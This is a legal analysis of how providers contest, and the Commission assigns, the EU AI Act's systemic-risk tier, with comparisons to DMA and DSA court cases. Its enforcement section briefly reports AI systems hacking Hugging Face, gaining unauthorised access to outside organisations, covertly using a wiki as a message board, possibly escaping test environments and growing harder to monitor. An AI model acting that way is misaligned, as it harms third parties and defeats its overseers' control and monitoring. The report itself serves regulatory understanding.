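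To make such comparisons, officials need reliable results for the leading models as well as for the challenger. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. If ENISA shared its results, the Commission could better judge how strong the best models were at cyberattacks.

### Strong models that might be harmless

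Read literally, Article 52(2) is mainly about models with high-impact capabilities. It applies to a provider whose model "meets the condition" in Article 51(1)(a), and that condition is having those capabilities. A provider that argues its model is too weak is therefore disputing whether the model meets the condition. The Commission accepts that argument anyway, because systemic risks are by definition specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot present such risks.

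If a model has high-impact capabilities, its provider has to rely on the other parts of the definition of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues argue that these capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk. A provider could therefore try to show that its model's risks are not significant, not specific to those capabilities or unable to spread at scale.

A provider could argue, for instance, that its model adds no serious risk beyond what older models already present. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of "specific" and conclude that a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones, though they would prefer a broader definition. On their reading, false statements by chatbots may not qualify, because larger and newer models generally make fewer of them, although those they do make may be more convincing. So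 a provider whose model matched the best ones at translation and summarising, but was no better than an old model at biology, hacking or acting on its own, could argue that its strengths create no systemic risk.

A provider could also point to a small number of users. This argument is weaker, because under the definition a risk can be significant due to either the model's reach or its foreseeable harm. A model with 50 customers could still present a systemic risk if one of them could use it to make a biological weapon. A company that used its model only inside one narrow product, and let nobody else build on it, could instead argue that the risk could not spread along the value chain.

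The preamble gives some support to arguments about users and distribution. It lists a model's "release and distribution strategies" among the influences on systemic risk, and allows for thresholds based partly on how a provider will market the model and how many people it may affect. But a company can change its sales plans quickly. The Commission also does not accept safeguards as grounds for leaving the tier, and it might well treat a promise to keep the model small or private as a safeguard.

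The provider also has to prove the absence of systemic risk, which is loosely defined. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that systemic risk in the Act works less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for uncertainty about general-purpose models. If he is right, the provider has to remove that uncertainty, which is hard for a new and very capable model. The best ground for rebuttal is probably that the model's abilities are uneven, because officials can at least test for that.

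### Whether safeguards should count

Under paragraph 40, a provider may not argue that its model presents no systemic risk because of mitigations, whether already in place or only planned. Most developers of strong models would want to make this argument. Mitigations include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and restricting who can use it. In the Commission's view, the model still poses systemic risks, and the provider has to keep assessing and mitigating them. The provider can use the same safeguards to fulfil its duties under Article 55.

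The main argument for this rule is that the alternative would be circular. Suppose a very capable model left the upper tier because its filters were excellent. Its provider would then have no duty under Article 55 to keep mitigating the risk, protect the model against theft or report serious incidents. It might weaken the filters to please its customers. The provider would have to notify the Commission again after a substantial change, but the Commission would be relying on the provider to report that it had weakened its own safeguards.

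Safeguards are also easier to remove than abilities are to acquire. The preamble lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the influences on systemic risk. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further until it stops refusing, and a filter on a company's servers can't restrict someone who has stolen the weights. Planned safeguards are even weaker evidence because nobody can test them at the time of filing.

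Hacker and colleagues give the best example on the other side, a hypothetical model that is among the most advanced but cannot create systemic risk, perhaps because it has "near-perfect guardrails". If high capabilities were enough, the law would classify this model as a systemic risk even though it presented none. They use the example to support their general reading of Article 51, but it also counts against paragraph 40. The test in Article 52(2) is whether a model presents systemic risks, and a risk that a safeguard has reliably removed is arguably no longer there.

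Google (2023) made a related argument in a lobbying paper while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. It called compute thresholds unsuitable for measuring risk and preferred performance tests, partly because they "take account of safety measures". It compared these tests to crash tests for cars. The comparison supports measuring how well a safeguard works, but it is less helpful to a company that wants to avoid the upper tier, because a car maker whose cars do well in crash tests still has to have its next car tested. Article 55 imposes a similar continuing duty.

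I think the circularity argument is stronger, and the rule burdens a careful company less than it may appear to. If the company's safeguards are as good as it believes, it has already done much of the work that Article 55 requires. It still has to document that work, report incidents and protect the model's weights, but these are sensible requirements for a company whose safety case depends on its safeguards working.

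The rule is harder to apply to limits a developer builds into the model. One company might leave virology papers out of its training data, so that its model never becomes good at virology. Another might train on the papers and then teach its model to refuse questions about them. The second has clearly used a mitigation, but the first can present the same safety decision as a missing capability, and paragraph 35 encourages it to describe how it selected its data. Treating them differently makes sense, because an attacker usually has to do more work to teach a model a subject than to stop it from refusing. The guidelines do not address techniques that fall between these cases, such as further training to remove knowledge the model has already learned.

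### What could happen to Plover

Filing a rebuttal does not suspend any duties. Suppose Plover's developer notifies the Commission on 1 March and argues that the model will be too weak for the upper tier. Training starts on 1 April and takes 12 weeks at a steady pace. Plover therefore passes 10^25 FLOP after ten weeks, on 10 June.

**The Commission accepts the arguments in May.** Plover has not yet reached the threshold, so the upper-tier duties never begin. This is the best result for the company and a good reason to file early. But the Commission has no deadline for deciding, so the company cannot count on a decision in time.

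If the Commission accepts the arguments on 1 October, the upper-tier duties end on the day it informs the company. Under paragraph 42, acceptance has no effect on the earlier period, so the company should have carried out those duties from 10 June to 1 October. Acceptance would not excuse a failure to protect the weights properly in August. The ordinary duties for general-purpose models continue.

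After the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the company must notify it again if the company learns of a substantial change in the facts behind the decision, including a future change. For example, the company would have to report a plan for new reinforcement learning that would raise Plover's score from 50 to 80 percent. It must also notify the Commission if it discovers that the decision relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then change its acceptance to a rejection. It can also designate Plover later under the separate criteria in Annex XIII, even if the facts in the original filing were correct.

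**The Commission rejects the arguments on 1 October.** Plover therefore stays in the upper tier, and the duties count from 10 June. A company that had waited for the result before acting would be almost four months late. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now restrict access to a model as well as fine its provider, so the company would risk Plover's place on the EU market.

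The company could ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, but it would have no clear right to ask the Commission to reassess the model. Article 52(5) allows requests for reassessment after six months, but only for models that the Commission has designated under Article 52(4). This does not cover a provider that tried and failed to rebut the presumption, so on the wording of the Act, that provider has fewer options than one whose model the Commission designated on its own initiative. This may be an oversight, since both models will fall behind the most advanced models at the same rate.

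**The Commission has not decided by the following spring.** The duties have applied since 10 June. The company is in much the same position as if it had lost, except that it has no reasoned decision to challenge. It could sue the Commission for failing to act, but Plover might be obsolete before the case ended.

Unless the decision comes before 10 June, the company has to prepare for the upper tier as if it expected its rebuttal to fail. It must pay for evaluations, security and incident reporting, and winning later saves only the costs it has not yet incurred. The saving is largest for a model the company expects to sell and update for years, or for an open-weight model that would regain the documentation exemptions.

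### Rebuttals so far

As of early December 2026, no AI provider appears to have announced a rebuttal under Article 52(2), and the Commission does not appear to have published a decision on one. Unpublished rebuttals and decisions may exist, because providers file in confidence and Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions. Even the promised list of upper-tier models would not identify accepted rebuttals, since it would simply omit the models concerned.

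The companies with the strongest models have little to gain from trying to rebut the presumption. They could hardly argue that their models were far behind the most advanced ones, and paragraph 40 prevents them from relying on their safeguards. At least one has filed the kind of incident report that the upper tier requires. According to Cornelißen, the Commission confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI had submitted one after its agents used a wiki in Graz as a message board.

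A rebuttal is more likely to come from a company slightly above the threshold whose model is well behind its competitors'. Mätzler infers from the first information requests that the AI Office expects providers to have checked the criteria for systemic risk already, so such companies should know how their models measure against them. But to succeed, they would have to document in detail how much worse their model is than competing ones, which may contradict what they tell customers.

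## How the Commission designates a model

The procedure described so far relies on the provider to count its own compute and notify the Commission. Designation is a decision by which the Commission can put a particular model in the upper tier without relying on the provider. The AI Act provides for this in two situations. Article 52(1) covers a model that the provider should have notified but didn't. Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) cover a model that belongs in the upper tier based on the criteria in Annex XIII, even if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP.

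Under paragraph 46 of the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a provider that failed to notify the Commission has had the upper-tier duties since its model met the legal condition, which may be long before the decision. If the Commission instead designates a model under Annex XIII, the duties begin on the day it informs the provider.

### Models that the provider should have notified

The developer of another imaginary model, Curlew, trains it with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and never notifies the Commission. Training passes 10^25 FLOP on 1 May 2027. An engineer reports the model that autumn, and the Commission designates it on 15 January 2028. The duties have applied since 1 May, so the developer is more than eight months behind on risk assessment and security. Under paragraph 45, the Commission can also fine the developer for failing to notify.

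The developer could not count on avoiding a fine by waiting. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which contains detailed rules on model evaluations and fines, gives the European Commission five years to impose one. If the conduct is continuing, as a failure to notify probably is, the five years start only when it stops. A formal request for information restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years.

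In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 52(1) covers any model "presenting systemic risks of which it [the Commission] has not been notified". The guidelines apply it more narrowly, only where the provider broke its duty to notify.

The difference affects strong models below the compute threshold. A model as capable as the best models has high-impact capabilities, so on a literal reading of the Act it is already in the upper tier and its provider should already have notified the Commission. But under a footnote in the guidelines, only the compute threshold and the rule on large modifications of upper-tier models trigger the duty to notify for now. A provider that relied on the footnote would have a good defence against a fine. The Commission would almost certainly designate the model under Annex XIII instead, and the provider's duties would begin later.

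### The criteria in Annex XIII

Annex XIII lists seven criteria (the first part of the annex appears in Prighter's *Annex XIII*). It does not weight them or set a minimum score. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the Commission should base its decision on an overall assessment of the criteria.

| Criterion | How it could bring in a model below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | A very large model may use few of its parameters for each token, which keeps its training compute low |
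| (b) Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens | A model may learn from excellent data, such as text written by a stronger model |
| (c) Training compute, or other signs of it such as cost, time and energy use | A model may be just below the threshold, or its provider may publish no compute figure |
| (d) Input and output modalities, meaning the kinds of data the model takes in and produces | A model may handle a sensitive kind of data, such as biological sequences, or lead its field in video |
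| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including the tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and its tools | A model may match the best ones in tests despite a smaller training run |
| (f) High impact on the EU market through its reach, which the law presumes at 10,000 registered business users established in the EU | Thousands of companies may build on a cheap, mid-sized model |
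| (g) Number of registered end-users | A smaller model may run a very popular chatbot |

The parameter count is most useful for mixture-of-experts models. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 30 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its training takes roughly

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP,

about a quarter of the threshold. A dense model with 30 billion parameters would take the same compute but have much less room to store knowledge.

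Criterion (c) lets officials consider how close a model below the compute threshold came to it. The other signs, such as energy use, also help them check a provider's compute figure. At the 50 percent utilisation that the Commission assumed in its own examples, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would use about 3.9 gigawatt-hours. If a company claimed 4 × 10^24 FLOP on such chips but its data centre had used three times the electricity needed for that, officials would have good reason to question that figure. They might then find that the provider should have notified the Commission.

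Under criterion (d), the Commission is supposed to consider the state of the art for each modality, so it could compare a video model with other video models instead of with the best language models. The 2025 guidelines contain no thresholds for this comparison. Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a modality, but it applies only to general-purpose models, so a model that can only design proteins is too narrow. A language model that can also read and write DNA could qualify, and it might need far less compute than the largest language models.

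Test results are probably the best ground for designating a small model, since they measure ability directly. They also capture improvements that barely affect the compute count. Heron would be a candidate because it is good at finding software flaws. It is unclear whether one such strength is enough for designation, just as it is unclear in a rebuttal.

### Whether popularity is enough

The two criteria about users could cover a model that is far less capable than the best ones. A company that sells cheap access to a decent model might well reach 10,000 business users in the EU, and the law would then presume that the model has a high impact on the market.

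Some of the wording suggests that the Commission could designate such a model for its popularity alone. Article 51(1)(b) refers to capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to the upper-tier standard, and lawmakers would hardly have added two criteria about users if only capabilities mattered. However, Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model "as presenting systemic risks", and the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. The presumption at 10,000 users covers only the model's effect on the market, not the rest of that definition.

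The second reading fits the Act better. The Commission can reasonably let user numbers decide whether to designate a model slightly behind the leaders, since a fault in a widely used model would affect more people. But a designation based on user numbers alone would be easy to challenge in court.

The user criteria also work badly for open-weight models. People who download a model's weights from a public site usually don't register with its developer, so a model could run on a million computers and have no registered users.

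### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can start an Annex XIII designation on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from its panel of independent scientists. Under Article 90, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the upper tier. Article 52(4) mentions only the first kind of alert, although the second is directly about the tier. This should make little practical difference, because the Commission can act on its own initiative after either kind.

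The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows members of the panel to start preparing an alert at any time, but requires a simple majority of the panel's members to issue it, which is 31 on a full panel of 60. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the alert must include the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and a justification.

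Companies and campaign groups can't issue alerts, though they may be able to give the panel evidence. If at least three panel members ask, the chair can have the secretariat organise a hearing with outside groups. The Commission must then publish the names of those who took part and the hearing's conclusions.

Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or require the provider to take measures. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only when that information arrives. Before taking any of these steps, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. If it decides to take none, it closes the alert.

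The two-week limit therefore applies to the decision to investigate. A designation may come much later, and the regulation sets no deadline for it.

The AI Office could also close an alert without explaining its decision publicly. The regulation requires it to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information from a provider, but not when it closes an alert. The list of panel documents that the secretariat must publish does not expressly mention alerts either, so the public might never find out if 31 scientists warned about a model and the office disagreed.

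Panel members may also have trouble collecting evidence for an alert, because they cannot require a company to answer questions. The rapporteur, the member whom the secretariat has appointed to lead a task, can ask the AI Office to require it to answer if a third of the panel supports the request. The office can refuse. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors appointed to help may see the answers.

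Panel members are also paid only for work that the AI Office requests, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative are not paid for it. They will find it much easier to build a case against a model like Heron, which they can download and test themselves, than against a secretive company's model.

### Getting evidence from the provider

The AI Office has more power to collect evidence than the panel. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to supply documents and information. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if the provider doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it. Officials would often need this power to designate a model, since the provider may be the only one that knows how many business users it has.

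Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. Regulation 2026/1755, in force since 10 August 2026, explains what access it can demand. The European Commission must specify the technical means and the deadline in its decision, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It can include:

- an API, through which evaluators send the model requests as a customer would;
- the model's source code and weights;
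- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while it is running.

The Commission can ask for any level of access that the provider's own employees have. Access to the weights is especially useful for deciding on a tier, because evaluators can then train away a model's refusals and measure the abilities those refusals would hide. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record the Commission's tests. Otherwise the provider could read the questions and train the model to do badly on them.

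It is less clear whether Article 92 covers the models for which designation matters most. The article allows evaluations to check whether a provider is complying with its duties, if its answers to an information request were insufficient. It also allows evaluations to investigate risks from general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which normally means models already in the upper tier.

The provider of a lower-tier model might therefore object that its duties concern documentation and copyright, and that testing the model's hacking ability would reveal nothing about either. The Commission could reply that it has to measure the model's capabilities to find out which duties apply. This is a sensible reading, because an investigation that could begin only after designation would be little help in deciding whether to designate. But the provider could still use its objection to argue for delay.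 In Heron's case, the Commission could avoid the dispute by downloading the publicly available weights.

### Who runs the tests

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or through EU procurement rules, and it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Before appointing an expert, it must consider:

- any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider;
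- the expert's previous appointments to evaluate models for the Commission;
- the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

Experts must also declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and follow security protocols.

A recent contract with an AI company does not automatically disqualify an expert. A ban would be simpler, but it could exclude many of the people who know how to test advanced models, because AI companies hire them to do it. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission may then end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the legal criteria.

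These rules focus on independence from companies. They do not expressly prevent a scientist who voted for an alert from testing the same model afterwards. That scientist may be well qualified, but the provider could reasonably object that the tester had already called its model dangerous.

### The provider's right to be heard

Regulation 2026/1755 also contains detailed hearing rules, but they apply only to fines. A provider facing a fine receives the Commission's preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider also gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts it names can usually see the full file if they don't show it to the provider.

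Decisions under Article 52 have no equivalent rules. Curlew's developer would get the whole procedure before a fine, but before the designation it would have to rely on Article 41 of the EU's Charter, which gives it general rights to be heard, to see its file and to be given reasons. The guidelines mention these rights only for rejected rebuttals, but the Charter binds the Commission regardless.

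But the Charter doesn't specify how many days a provider has to reply or whether its outside experts may see rivals' test results. The Commission could fill both gaps by voluntarily following its rules on fines when it designates a model.

The provider has about two months after the decision to ask the EU's General Court to annul it. It might argue that the Commission misread the Act, ignored the provider's procedural rights or made a serious mistake about the model. If the court agrees, it can annul the designation, but it can't replace the Commission's assessment with its own. When it reviews a fine, however, it can change the amount. The duties continue during the case unless the court suspends them. EU judges have already handled similar challenges from online platforms.

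### Asking for a reassessment

A provider can also ask the Commission to reassess a designation. Under Article 52(5), the provider must wait six months after the decision and give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. The Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess the model, and it has no deadline. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

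Suppose the Commission designates Heron on 1 February 2027 because of its ability to find software flaws. The developer can request reassessment from 1 August. If the leading models have become far better at finding flaws by then, the developer has a good new reason for its request, since Heron would no longer match them. A large fall in the number of Heron's users could also support the request if the Commission had relied on the model's reach.

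A mistake in the original decision is harder to correct this way. If the developer knew in February that the tests were faulty, the fault is not a new reason, and the developer should have gone to court. If it discovers the fault in June, the time limit for going to court has passed, and the Commission could still say that the fault existed at the time of the decision. The developer would have to argue that the discovery itself is the new reason. The Act doesn't settle whether it is, but refusing to consider the argument would keep a model in the upper tier because of a bad test.

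Like a provider whose rebuttal failed, Curlew's developer cannot request reassessment, because Article 52(5) covers only designations under Article 52(4). This limit makes some sense, since Curlew was in the upper tier before the Commission acted and the Commission has no Annex XIII assessment of it to repeat. But it leaves the developer with no clear way to ask for a lower tier when newer models overtake Curlew.

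### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office still turns first to technical discussions with providers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

Sources differ on when the office first used its formal powers. Mätzler dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026. That fits Euractiv's report of 26 August, in which Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had first used its powers that week. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported requests to dozens of companies on 1 September, which may be when the news reached a wider audience.

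Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but she told Euractiv that they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked the recipients how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

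On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported a later, narrower inquiry, in which the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after out-of-control AI systems carried out several cyberattacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the documents the companies volunteered had not satisfied the AI Office. In one incident, OpenAI's AI hacked Hugging Face. In another, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

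*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month.

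The reported questions concern what the companies do about risk, not which tier their models belong in. One legal dispute could still affect designation. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. If the Act does not apply to a model before its release, the Commission probably can't designate it before then either, however dangerous it is.

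### No known designations and no public list

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation, whether for a missing notification or under Annex XIII. It also does not appear to have published the list of upper-tier models that Article 52(6) requires.

The lack of designations may mean that the system is working. The companies with the largest training runs are well above the compute threshold, and if they have notified the Commission, it has no reason to designate their models. But the Commission may also have missed models it should designate. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warn that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.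 Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, according to Martino Lena.

The missing list makes it harder for companies that modify other people's models to know their duties, which can depend on the original model's tier. They have to ask the original developer or guess the tier from the training compute. If the Commission designated Heron, a guess based on its 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute would wrongly put it in the lower tier.

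## What EU platform cases show about contesting a tier

No AI provider appears to have publicly contested its tier, but large online companies have contested theirs since 2023 under two EU laws that the Commission also enforces. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose services many businesses rely on to reach customers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on the platforms and search engines with the most users. The DMA cases are the closer comparison because the DMA has a similar rebuttal rule.

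### Thresholds, arguments and deadlines

Under Article 3(1) of the DMA, a gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, provide a service that is an important gateway between businesses and users, and hold an entrenched and durable position. Proving all this from scratch for every company would take years, so Article 3(2) presumes each feature from figures. The General Court (2024) listed them in its judgment on TikTok:

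| Feature | The law presumes it if |
|---|---|
| Significant impact | The company had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and offers the service in at least three member states |
| Important gateway | The service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last year |
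| Entrenched position | The service met both user thresholds in each of the last three years |

A company that meets the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission. Under Article 3(5), it may argue in the notification that it is an exception and not a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper must have all three features, so the company only has to disprove one.

The Commission has 45 working days from a complete notification to decide. It may reject the arguments immediately if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions. If they do, it may open a market investigation, which it should try to finish within five months.

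The AI Act gives providers two weeks to notify, sets the European Commission no deadline for ruling on a rebuttal, and has no investigation stage. Under the DMA, a company that manifestly calls a presumption into question gets an investigation, which it may still lose. The Commission's AI guidelines use the same phrase as the test for the final decision, so on paper an AI provider that passes the test has its rebuttal accepted.

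The Commission may not be that generous in practice. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, told the General Court that the Commission had applied two levels of proof in other DMA decisions. Arguments that manifestly called a presumption into question justified an investigation, but a company that wanted to avoid designation without an investigation had to make its case "clearly and comprehensively". The court found the distinction irrelevant to ByteDance because the Commission had rejected its arguments at the lower level. Officials who doubted an AI provider's evidence could not open such an investigation, so they might well demand the higher level.

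### Why TikTok's rebuttal failed

ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and attached arguments against all three presumptions. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, ByteDance replied a week later, and the Commission designated the company on 5 September. ByteDance sued. The court refused interim measures, then dismissed the case in July 2024 (case T-1077/23).

In court, ByteDance accepted that it met the thresholds. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the number required. ByteDance disputed how much it had to show to rebut the presumptions, arguing that raising doubts should be enough to get an investigation. The General Court set a higher standard, based on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in Article 3(5). A company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are in question.

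The court also ruled that the Commission cannot require a company to disprove a presumption conclusively, or to take excessive or unrealistic steps to support its case. The company can use non-numerical evidence, as long as it relates directly to one of the presumptions.

ByteDance argued that its impact on the EU market was small because most of its market value came from China and its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion. The court replied that the market value threshold concerns a company's worldwide value, and that ByteDance could use wealth from China to strengthen its position in Europe.

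ByteDance's main argument against the gateway presumption was that people do not depend on TikTok. About 82 percent of TikTok's users also used Instagram, and 77 percent used Facebook. But ByteDance's own data showed that, for every network it listed, more than 65 percent of users also used two others. If such overlap were enough for a rebuttal, hardly any social network could be a gatekeeper, although the DMA expressly covers social networks. The figures also left out how much time people spent on each platform.

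TikTok was smaller than its main rivals, but the Commission had found that it was about half the size of Facebook or Instagram and growing fast. In court, ByteDance argued that TikTok had only 5 to 10 percent of the combined users of nine platforms. The judges refused to consider this comparison because ByteDance had not included it in the original filing. They reasoned that the Commission has to designate gatekeepers quickly, so companies must present their evidence at the start. Companies can add evidence later only if it answers a point in the decision that they had no earlier chance to address.

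Finally, ByteDance called itself a challenger and pointed out that Meta and Alphabet had successfully copied TikTok's short-video format. The court agreed that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but found that it had since become a gatekeeper.

The Commission also made mistakes, but they didn't change the result because it had other sound reasons for rejecting ByteDance's arguments. It wrongly dismissed the company's EU turnover and its evidence about advertising as irrelevant. It also breached the company's right to be heard by finding that ByteDance had its own "ecosystem" of connected services without first telling the company it held this view.

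### The appeal

*The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary on the judgment, credited the court with clarifying the standard of proof "once and for all". ByteDance then appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe's top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026) described the case as the first gatekeeper appeal to reach that court.

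The court heard the appeal in May 2026. ByteDance argued that it only had to call its gatekeeper status into question, not prove it wrong (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). It also repeated its point that people use several platforms. A lawyer for the Commission answered that particular groups of users might still depend on TikTok (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*).

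On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Biondi, who advises the judges before they rule, recommended that they dismiss the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi would keep the General Court's standard. On Biondi's reading, a company's arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses", and if they are, the Commission has to open an investigation, even though Article 3(5) uses the word "may".

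Schrepel contrasts this with ordinary EU competition law, where the authority has the burden of proof and companies can bring new evidence to court. He searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it only in the TikTok judgment. The Court of Justice does not have to follow Biondi's advice, and it does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

### Services that escaped designation

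Although the standard is high, many DMA rebuttals have succeeded. These are the main results from 2023 and 2024:

| Service | Commission's decision on the rebuttal | Market investigation? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Rejected | No | September 2023 |
| Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's web browser | Accepted | No | September 2023 |
| Apple's iMessage; Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service | Accepted | Yes | February 2024 |
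| TikTok's and X's advertising services | Accepted | No | May 2024 |
| X (formerly Twitter) | Accepted | Yes | October 2024 |

Ten services avoided designation in just over a year, which is more than the word "exceptionally" might suggest. Several were minor products of very large companies. The market-value threshold applies to the whole company, so a service can meet it mainly because its owner is worth so much.

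Microsoft's filing is an example of a good rebuttal. According to the General Court, Microsoft gave the Commission data showing that Bing accounted for 3.6 percent of search activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search. Edge accounted for 5.8 percent of browser activity and was ten times smaller than Chrome. ByteDance cited the Commission's decisions on Bing and Edge in its case, but it had not included comparable data in its notification. Its service was also half the size of the market leaders, which put it in a very different position from Bing and Edge.

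The Commission can also designate a service that doesn't meet the thresholds, much as it can designate an AI model under Annex XIII. It did this in April 2024 with iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system. iPadOS was close to the threshold of 45 million users but below it, and it had 11 times the required number of business users. The investigation took less than eight months.

Later court cases have tested other parts of the procedure. Apple objected to the Commission treating the versions of its App Store for different devices as one service. Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the General Court sided with the Commission because all the versions connect app developers with users. The court also ruled Apple's claims about iMessage inadmissible. In June 2026, Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow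 to European Commission* (2026) reported that Meta had won a partial victory against the Commission.

Competitors can go to court as well. Opera, which makes a rival browser, challenged the Commission's decision not to designate Edge and lost on 2 September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*). InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-357/24 (Opera Norway v Commission)* (2026) lists both Opera's right to sue and an alleged legal error among the issues, so the judges apparently considered the substance of its complaint. A competitor of an AI provider might bring a similar challenge, but only if it found out about the decision, which the Commission need not publish.

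### Counting users under the Digital Services Act

The DSA relies on one number, monthly users in the EU, and has no rebuttal procedure. The Commission can designate a platform or search engine with at least 45 million users, about 10 percent of the EU population. Companies must publish their user numbers every six months. If the Commission wants to use other data, it must give the company 10 working days to respond.

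Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that in August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. ChatGPT's designation depends on how many people use the service and does not determine the AI Act tier of the models behind it.

A company can still dispute the count. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own stock and also hosts other sellers. The Commission counted everyone who used the site each month, more than 83 million people. Zalando argued that only about 31 million should count, a figure it estimated from the other sellers' share of sales by value.

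In September 2025 the General Court dismissed Zalando's challenge (case T-348/23). The judges interpreted the law's scope themselves and agreed with Zalando that its own retail business was not an online platform. But Zalando could not separate the visitors who had seen other sellers' offers from those who had not, so the Commission was entitled to count them all. In effect, the company had to supply the data needed to reduce its count. Zalando said it would appeal.

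Amazon challenged the rule itself. It argued that lawmakers had been wrong to include marketplaces, because online shops do not create the systemic risks the DSA addresses, and that the extra duties violated its fundamental rights, including its freedom to conduct a business. The General Court rejected this challenge too in November 2025 (case T-367/23). It gave lawmakers broad discretion and considered only whether they had made a manifest error in deciding that marketplaces with more than 45 million users could pose such risks. Here the court deferred to the legislature's choice of rule, whereas in the Zalando case it reviewed how the Commission had applied the rule to one company.

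### How far the comparison goes

No court has ruled on Article 52 of the AI Act, so any lesson for AI providers is an inference from similar wording. The safest inference is that providers should have a right to be heard. The DMA's list of decisions that require a hearing does not include the kind ByteDance received, but the General Court held that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gave the company that right anyway. Providers would probably have little time to respond, since ByteDance had one week to answer the preliminary views. A provider that went to court over a missed hearing would also have to show that the result might have been different with one.

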